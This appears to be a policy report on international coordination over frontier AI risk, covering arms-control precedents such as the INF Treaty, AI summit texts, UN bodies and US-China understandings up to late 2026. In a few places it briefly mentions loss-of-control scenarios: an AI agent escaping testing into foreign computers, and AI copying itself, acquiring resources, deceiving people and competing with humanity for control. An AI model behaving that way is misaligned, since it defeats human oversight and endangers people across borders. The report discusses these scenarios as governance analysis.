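# International coordination on frontier AI risk: why it has been a niche topic and what would make it a serious geopolitical problem

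## What is international coordination on frontier AI risk, and what must an agreement settle?

International coordination on frontier AI risk is governments' joint effort to deal with dangers that the most capable AI systems may pose to several countries at once. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Unlike software built for a single job, a general-purpose model can write computer code, answer questions about chemistry and plan a series of steps towards a goal. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take several months' use of thousands of high-end AI chips as the scale at which rules on frontier development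 would apply.

### Why one state's restraint may not be enough

Companies do most frontier AI development, and a government can regulate those on its territory without other countries' agreement. The case for international coordination rests on harms that would cross borders. One is loss of human control, in which a highly capable system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Another is misuse, especially in biological and cyber attacks, where AI could reduce the skill an attacker needs. A pathogen or malware from one country can do damage in any other. A race between states to build stronger systems would make both dangers worse, because a government or company that expects its rival to take fewer precautions has a reason to do the same, even if it would rather be careful.

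People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Baker and colleagues themselves describe the comparison with nuclear war as a debated view, but one that might become the consensus after an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss. They also explain why a state's restraint may not protect it. Suppose an AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction unless its developers secured it well. A state that declines to build the system gives up any advantage it offers, and still faces the same terrorists if a rival builds it carelessly.

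In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the problem mathematically. In the main example, a follower country is six months behind a leader and advances both through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already discovered. That learning supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes twelve months, not six. A pause by the leader alone therefore gives more time than its lead suggests, but only a limited amount. In this example, some domestic safety rules lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raise the global chance, because they slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Gan presents the numbers as assumptions of a scenario, and they have no value as forecasts, but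 the mechanism is useful. It also allows for the opposite case, in which a state with a very long lead could remove much of the danger, at least for a while, by restraining its own developers.

### Dialogue, standards, confidence-building and limits

Governments can coordinate to different degrees. Dialogue commits them to little beyond meeting and explaining their views. Shared standards are common definitions, tests or practices that each state or company applies at home. A confidence-building measure lowers mistrust without limiting what a state may build, for instance through advance notices, exchanges of data or a direct line for emergencies. The line between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis is the famous example, and Krepon, in *A Handbook of Confidence Building Measures For Regional Security*, points to similar lines between the heads of military operations in India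 and Pakistan. Under a more demanding measure, the Stockholm Document of 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states had to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead and could not refuse small teams of foreign officers who came to check. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts only five such challenge inspections in 1987, the first full year.

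Binding limits forbid or cap something, and a state that exceeds them breaks an obligation. The same measure can be a shared standard or a binding limit. A common test of how much a new model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction is a shared standard as long as developers run it voluntarily. It becomes a binding limit once states bind themselves to hold back any model that fails until its developers have dealt with the risk, which is one of the rules Baker and colleagues use as an illustration. In this report, an agreement is any deal between states, a treaty is an agreement that binds them under international law, and a party is a state that has accepted the obligations.

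Rivals can accept limits from each other because they share some interests. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic case for this in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the source of what was still the most widely used definition of arms control, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They argued that even the military relation between potential enemies contains "strong elements of mutual interest". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is cooperation on those interests, and it requires neither friendship nor trust. It does not even have to mean fewer weapons, as the 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* states explicitly.

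The idea applies to AI to the extent that states share interests there. No government gains from a system that nobody controls, or from a terrorist group with an engineered pathogen. But frontier AI also promises better medicine, education and research, so a state gives up more by limiting it than by limiting missiles. Donald Brennan, another early theorist, proposed judging a control by whether it reduces existing hazards by more than the risk it introduces. Baker and colleagues warn of such risks for AI, where inspection without safeguards could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

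### Seven questions for any agreement

A statement that AI needs international cooperation leaves nearly everything open. Seven questions turn it into something that negotiators could work on:

1. What does the agreement limit? The object might be chips, training, a dangerous capability or a particular use, and the parties need a definition that they can apply to a doubtful case.
2. Whom does it bind? States sign, but companies build the systems, and a state outside the agreement may carry on.
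3. How do the parties check compliance? This is verification, the tools and procedures by which each party satisfies itself that the others keep their word.
4. Who judges a dispute? Evidence is often ambiguous, and the accused will usually deny the charge.
5. What follows a breach? Enforcement covers whatever the parties do to deter, stop or punish a violation.
6. What comes first? A party that gives something up before it can inspect the other side takes a risk, and the order of steps can reduce it.
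7. How does the agreement end? It may expire, come up for review or let a party leave after notice.

An emergency line requires answers to only a few of these questions, but a cap on what states may build requires answers to all seven. An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a complete set of answers looks like and what happens when some of them are weak.

### A worked case: the INF Treaty of 1987

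The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a crisis over missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to station new American missiles there while offering negotiations. According to the history that accompanies the treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty*, the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the American deployments began, formal talks resumed in March 1985, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It entered into force on 1 June 1988.

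The two sides agreed to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and never to build or flight-test such missiles again. They also had to agree on how to measure range. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in any test. Because a cruise missile can turn in the air, its range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. If one missile fell within the limits, so did every missile of that type. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the limits did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and each side could reuse the warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it destroyed.

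By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 654 SS-20s among the Soviet missiles and, among the American ones, 234 Pershing IIs, the American ballistic missile that most worried Moscow. Europe was still in danger, because the Soviet Union could aim its longer-range missiles at the same targets, as the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, conceded to the Senate. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Inspectors may establish that a developer stayed under some technical threshold, but somebody still has to show that the threshold reduces the risk.

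At first, the United States and the Soviet Union were the treaty's only parties. The United States insisted on excluding British and French forces, and China took no part. Allies were still involved, because inspectors needed access to bases in seven European countries where the two powers kept missiles or related facilities. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States treated twelve of the new states as successors to Soviet obligations, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine participated actively.

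For verification, each side gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and sites and updated the data every six months. Each watched the other by satellite, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Inspection on the ground was new, although the United States had proposed it for more than thirty years with little success. Inspectors checked the opening figures at the declared sites, watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed the closure of bases. They could also make short-notice visits, but only to listed sites. Each side was allowed 20 of these a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five, a total of 185. Up to 30 inspectors lived permanently outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the gates. Harahan reports that initial American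 estimates for the work were up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

Official sources give different numbers for INF Treaty inspections. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American envoy Stephen Steiner gave 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties. The U.S. State Department fact sheet, published five days earlier, gives 851 and 540 for the same counts. That looks like a labelling error, since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two numbers. An earlier count also supports his figure for American inspections. Excluding permanent monitoring at the plants, the figures in the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) add up to 459 American inspections by June 1994, and using all the remaining short-notice visits would bring the total to 539.

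The timetable let each side check the other's data before it had given up much. The parties exchanged data at signature and updated them within 30 days of entry into force. Inspectors then had until day 90 to compare the lists with what was at the bases. The parties had to eliminate missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres within 18 months. They had to reduce longer-range missiles in two stages, first to equal ceilings by month 29 (for example, no more than 180 warheads on deployed missiles) and then to zero by the end of the third year.

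The text provides much less on disputes and breaches. Either party could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, which was made up of the parties themselves, with no outside judge. The commission handled practical matters well. It met 26 times up to May 2001, and the parties agreed on 16 amendments to their document on inspection procedures. But it could settle an accusation of cheating only if the accused party agreed, and the treaty's articles set no penalty for a violation.

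The INF Treaty had no expiry date. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it had to say what those events were. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that the US president could make that decision without Congress. The inspections had a fixed term of thirteen years and stopped on 31 May 2001, while the ban continued.

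According to the US intelligence director, Daniel Coats, Russia began covert work on a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Coats said that Russia first tested it to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was lawful for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, and by combining the two sets of tests developed a mobile missile of banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was below 480 kilometres. Continued inspections might not have caught the programme, because by Coats's account it relied on an exemption in the rules as well as on secrecy.

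The Congressional Research Service chronology shows that the treaty's own procedures could do little to resolve such a charge. The United States raised its concerns in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. The commission discussed the matter in November 2016 and December 2017, without result. Meanwhile, the United States had considered new missiles of its own, and it announced economic measures against the Russian manufacturers. In October 2018 President Trump said that the United States would withdraw, citing both Russia's conduct and China's absence from the treaty. At a last meeting in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles of the banned range. The United States refused because a display could not establish the missile's range, and it demanded that Russia destroy the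 missile. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

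## What has been agreed and drafted so far, and what is missing?

The INF Treaty contained detailed answers to most of the seven questions but little detail on disputes and breaches. On AI, governments have so far produced four summit declarations, two United Nations bodies, one treaty and several understandings between the United States and China. Companies have added a set of promises. Few of these texts limit anything, and the AI treaty exempts much of the work that makes frontier AI an international problem. Not every text needs to answer all seven questions, but a reader can still ask what each one would require a government or company to do differently.

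### Four summits and a set of company promises

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. The declaration set no limits on AI development or use. The summit's most lasting product was a scientific assessment, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Negotiators could use its account of the evidence as a starting point for defining a dangerous capability.

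At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. This is the closest any summit text comes to limiting what anyone may build. However, each company assesses its own models and chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply with very different limits. The commitments also include no penalty for a company that abandons them.

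In a ministerial statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on common thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to follow before the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministerial session but did not join the statement. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds. About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed its text on wider access to AI, jobs, sustainability and trustworthy systems. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

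The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the signatories at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which promoted voluntary initiatives such as a shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. The number of participating governments had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but none had accepted an obligation that another government could verify.

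### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. Under the resolution, its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not recommend a rule against it. It has no right to examine companies' models or demand their data. The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy, and it cannot adopt binding rules. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

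The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes the use of AI in military decisions, the one subject on which American and Chinese leaders have come close to a specific commitment. The UN bodies also lack support from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. It voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. In September, Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", as The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports.

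The only treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but a signature commits a state to little until it ratifies. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

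Parties to the convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to complain and consider whether to suspend or ban particular uses. Each party sets up its own domestic oversight and reports to a conference of all the parties. If two parties disagree about what the text means, they settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. A party can leave a little over three months after giving notice. The convention covers more of the seven questions than anything else governments have accepted on AI.

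The convention's main weakness is its exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that was training the world's most capable model but had not yet released it would therefore escape most of the obligations, even though a system that its developers could no longer control might become dangerous before release. China took no part in the negotiations, so even full ratification by the signatories would leave out one of the two main competitors in AI.

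### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024

The United States and China have dealt with each other on AI mostly at meetings between their leaders. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

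The promise is unusually clear for a text on AI. It covers one decision, which only a few people in each country could ever take. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise required little change from either. It also leaves room for AI to influence the decision. If software analysis of radar and satellite data indicated that missiles were on their way, a president would still decide how to respond, but might have ten minutes and no independent way to check the warning. The two leaders did not settle, at least in public, whether that counts as human control.

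They also did not provide any way to verify compliance. Inspectors could count launchers under the INF Treaty, but nobody can tell from a satellite photograph how much of a command system runs on software. The statement has no procedure for complaints and no consequence for a breach. It also has no rules on renewal or exit, so a successor could drop it without telling anyone.

### The dialogue and incident channel, September 2026

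Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments named the dialogue, set a date for its next exchange and made a plan for an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

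The two governments issued separate texts. The United States issued a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. China issued a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in full. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same wording on AI from the State Council, China's cabinet.

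The American and Chinese texts are nearly the same in substance. In both, the governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and agree to open a channel for incidents. The next exchange would happen "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list doesn't mention such an agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the foreign ministry, when asked about the term, replied that China "respects the US side's wording", which is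 far from agreeing to use it.

The choice of term is probably just a matter of branding for now, but it would matter more once officials had to write rules for the channel. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, whereas the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general. If the rules covered "SI incidents" without defining the term, a government could argue that an accident with a present-day system did not qualify. "AI incidents" would be too broad, since read literally it includes every self-driving car crash. The INF Treaty negotiators had to specify how to measure a missile's range for much the same reason.

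Neither text contains such a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent that an American company was testing broke out and entered computers in China, nothing published would oblige Washington to report it, and nothing sets a deadline or names the office responsible for reporting. Economic negotiators had at least discussed early warnings and the sharing of risk information in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. They may have settled more in private than the governments announced.

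China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the result in somewhat stronger terms. According to his account in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the leaders agreed to make good use of the dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Joint prevention would require more than an exchange of views. The two governments would have to say which misuse they meant and what each would do about it, and neither text contains such measures.

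There is still a case for taking the September deal seriously. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but they valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. A channel gives officials a reason to meet and decide who will take the other side's calls. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That could help if one side mistook an AI incident for an attack, although the list does not connect the memorandum with AI.

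### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out US aims for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange about testing would be the first item in any US-China understanding to deal directly with how developers build frontier AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

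The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

Everything known about the understanding's content comes from Bessent. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, the exchange on testing or the incident channel. Xi's remark is compatible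 with what Bessent said, but he had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so it is uncertain whether Beijing believes it has promised anything new.

An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's World Court, held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But Norway did not deny what the minister had said, because he had made a note of it himself. For Shenzhen there is no agreed record, and Bessent's own descriptions vary. In one sentence he says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target in a battle already under way. In another he says no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which might cover only the order to start the war.

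"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds, with no time to question it, is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless states define which decisions humans must make. He added that there were still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios would help states decide where to set a limit.

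The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than Lima did, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Even if both governments confirmed it in writing, it would restrict how armies use AI and leave developers free to build any system they liked. Bessent said it would not affect the competition between the two countries. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

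The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. About two weeks beforehand, Trump said that Xi planned to attend, according to a Russian report by AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit as a whole is unlikely to produce a multilateral text on AI. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda, and that his sources saw the summit mainly as a place for the two presidents to meet. A short written statement that confirmed the Shenzhen understanding, or named the contact points for the incident channel, would still be a real advance on what exists.

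### What researchers have drafted

Researchers are freer than diplomats to write down details, but for a long time they rarely did. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas observed that very few proposals for AI agreements discussed treaty design, meaning choices such as the agreement's form, its membership, how it adapts to new technology and the terms on which a state may leave.

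Much of the earlier work was about which existing institution to copy. In a 2023 literature review, Maas and Villalobos sorted the proposals into seven kinds of institution, from scientific panels to inspectorates and joint research laboratories. Comparisons with existing institutions are useful up to a point. If someone proposes a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, readers learn that it would have inspectors, but not what the inspectors would count or whether they could enter undeclared sites.

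*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, was one early exception. It proposed an international organisation that would certify whether a country's regulation met agreed standards. Other countries would close their markets to AI-related goods from countries that failed to meet them. The proposal specifies who would be bound, who would judge compliance and what would follow a breach, but it does not cover military AI.

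Verification has changed the most since 2024. Baker and colleagues examined six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale training and use, and Harack and colleagues wrote another long report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Villalobos and Maas's complaint is therefore out of date on verification. But Baker and colleagues study how to detect a violation and leave enforcement outside their scope, so their report has little on what a government should do after detecting one. Research can reasonably treat detection and enforcement separately, but a treaty should address them together, because how quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on how long the other parties need to respond.

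At least one group has since drafted a whole agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. The draft has articles on limits to training, the monitoring of chips, disputes, protective action against violators and withdrawal. But everyone who wrote it wants a very strict agreement, and they did not have to negotiate the text with anyone who wanted a looser one. It may therefore contain terms, such as those on disputes, that no government would accept.

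Villalobos and Maas's claim therefore needs narrowing. Treaty design is much less neglected than it was in 2024, but research on it is very uneven. Researchers have worked most on how to check compliance, which is also the question that involves the most engineering. They have worked much less on who would make the decision when the evidence is ambiguous, or on the order in which two rivals who distrust each other would take the first steps.

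The table below applies the seven questions to the main texts. "None" means that the text, or for Shenzhen the published reports of it, contains no answer. A missing answer on breaches matters less than a missing answer on limits, as the INF Treaty's record shows.

| Text | What it limits | Whom it binds | Checks | Who judges | After a breach | What comes first | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
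| Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations | Nothing | Nobody | None | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Models above each company's own risk thresholds | Signatory companies, voluntarily | Companies publish their frameworks | Each company | None | Frameworks due by the Paris summit | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | None | None | None | Scientific reports and discussion | None |
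| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Harm to rights and democracy, with wide exemptions | States that ratify | National oversight and reports to other parties | The parties, by negotiation | None | Five ratifications | Exit after about three months' notice |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | AI control over nuclear use | United States and China, politically | None | None | None | None | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Nothing | United States and China, politically | None | None | None | An exchange by or in November 2026 | None |
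| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Military action without human involvement, by Bessent's account | United States and China, if China agrees with that account | None | None | None | None | None |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Civilian AI below agreed standards | Countries, through their regulators | Certification | An international organisation | Loss of market access | Little detail | Little detail |
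| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Example rules on large-scale training and use | States and the developers they host | Detailed | Little detail | Out of scope | Building and testing the tools | Little detail |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, 2025 | Training above set amounts of computation | States that join | Detailed | A procedure in the draft | Protective action | Bringing chips under monitoring | Articles on duration and withdrawal |

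## Why has the subject been left largely to specialists?

Researchers have proposed fuller answers to the seven questions than any government has accepted. This may be because officials did not believe in the risk, or because the people who study catastrophes had little contact with those who study diplomacy. Or governments may have understood the danger but expected limits on AI to hurt them. Opinions about AI may also change too quickly for a treaty to keep up.

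The remedy depends on why the subject has been left to specialists. Better evidence might persuade a government that doubts the danger, but it would do little to move one that already accepts the danger and expects a limit to benefit its rival. Closer contact between the two professions would produce better drafts, but governments might still not read them.

### Disbelief, and the Geneva talks of May 2024

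If doubt about the risk were the main obstacle, officials would dismiss the risk when others raised it and leave it out of their own documents. They would also become more willing to accept limits as they took it more seriously. The talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024 are the best-documented test, because the two governments met specifically to discuss AI risk.

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and prepared the way for talks on AI between their governments. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list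 includes a defence ministry.

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a "trap" in any American proposal to restrict a capability. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming. Definitions vary, but AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. People who doubt that AGI is near see losing control of it as a remote worry.

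The governments' public accounts confirm the quarrel over export controls. According to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, Washington complained of the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Geopolitechs, which covered the Chinese account, reported very limited consensus and no material outcome. The report that runaway AI was dismissed, however, comes from participants' memories two years later. Changing the subject to chips doesn't show that a delegate thought the risk imaginary, since one who thought it real but cared more about chips would have done the same.

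China's record before Geneva suggests that it did not simply disbelieve in AI risks. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) also points to Beijing's own Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese research on technical safety, and joint papers by Chinese and foreign experts calling for policies to reduce AI risks.

Chinese officials have since become more explicit. In 2025, the country's internet regulator wrote that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself, acquire resources and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The regulator's September 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. The day before it appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks of AI. One of the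 six is a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). An American worried about loss of control would not list that risk, so the two governments may both fear AI but want protection from different things.

Some real doubt remains in China, though it seems to be more about when the risk might arrive than whether it is possible. Some engineers at leading Chinese companies told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that an existential threat looked distant because their own systems were months or more behind the American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may simply see more dangerous things. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, is more suspicious, telling the Los Angeles Times that Chinese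 technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind on purpose. The newspaper added that Beijing has a history of winning concessions in negotiations by claiming to be behind. If Remler is right, what Chinese delegates said in Geneva is poor evidence of what they believed.

By September 2026, Trump was the most prominent doubter. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports. Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed care, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

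Smaller powers may doubt that AI is important at all. Leicht argues this in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, citing a US plan that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union across tiers, and Leicht thinks both would have fought it harder if they had understood the stakes. That inference is a little too quick, because the Biden administration issued the plan in its last days and other governments could reasonably wait for the next administration to drop it, which it did.

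Disbelief therefore explains part of the neglect, especially in 2024. But disbelief can't be the only cause, because official concern in China about loss of control has grown since then, while official interest in slowing down has not.

### Two professions that rarely met

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If researchers on such risks had worked separately from scholars of international relations, there would probably be few academic papers on both subjects, and proposals would probably underestimate what states will refuse to give up. Governments would probably also become more active once the two groups started working together.

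There is good evidence of this separation. In *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (2021), Xiao, a doctoral student in international relations who had just read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, expressed surprise at how little attention the field had paid to such threats. Xiao blamed the field's focus on national interests, which scholars define narrowly as near-term military and economic strength. Even work on nuclear war follows this pattern. When Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had made war unwinnable, he considered only the harm to each belligerent. The field also concentrates on states and tends to overlook companies.

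In autumn 2022, *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, described the scholarly communities studying existential risk and international relations as "fundamentally disjointed". Most discussion of existential risk took place in moral and applied philosophy, and the article named only one notable exception, a project on the dangers of a war between the United States and China.

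The gap has narrowed slowly. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses theories of international relations to argue that a world system of governance would reduce the risk of extinction, and it still presents the link between international relations and extinction risk as novel. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes an emerging approach within security studies that treats humanity as one group whose survival matters and offers this as an alternative to national security. That article appeared in a mainstream journal of international political theory, whereas Xiao had published on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

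Academic separation is still a weak explanation for what governments did. The officials in Geneva did not need an introduction from academics. Close contact between scholars and governments does not guarantee quick results either. Schelling and Halperin published their classic book on arms control in 1961, when officials in Washington were listening to strategic theorists, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972.

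The separation probably had more effect on the proposals. Xiao advised researchers to look for measures that reduce states' economic and military capabilities as little as possible, because governments will resist large sacrifices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft asks for a very large one, a halt on the path to the most powerful systems. That may be justified if the danger is as great as the institute believes, but the draft does not explain why a government that disagrees would sign. Leicht similarly complains that researchers across the field treat international governance as a puzzle with a clever solution, and have made much more progress on designing institutions than on giving governments a reason to want them.

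### What each government would lose

Leicht thinks the subject has been left largely to specialists because no large AI power has an incentive to propose limits that the others could accept. He compares this to the naval arms race after the First World War, which was expensive and went on for years despite sound arguments against it. It stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the ships and the United States had little need for more.

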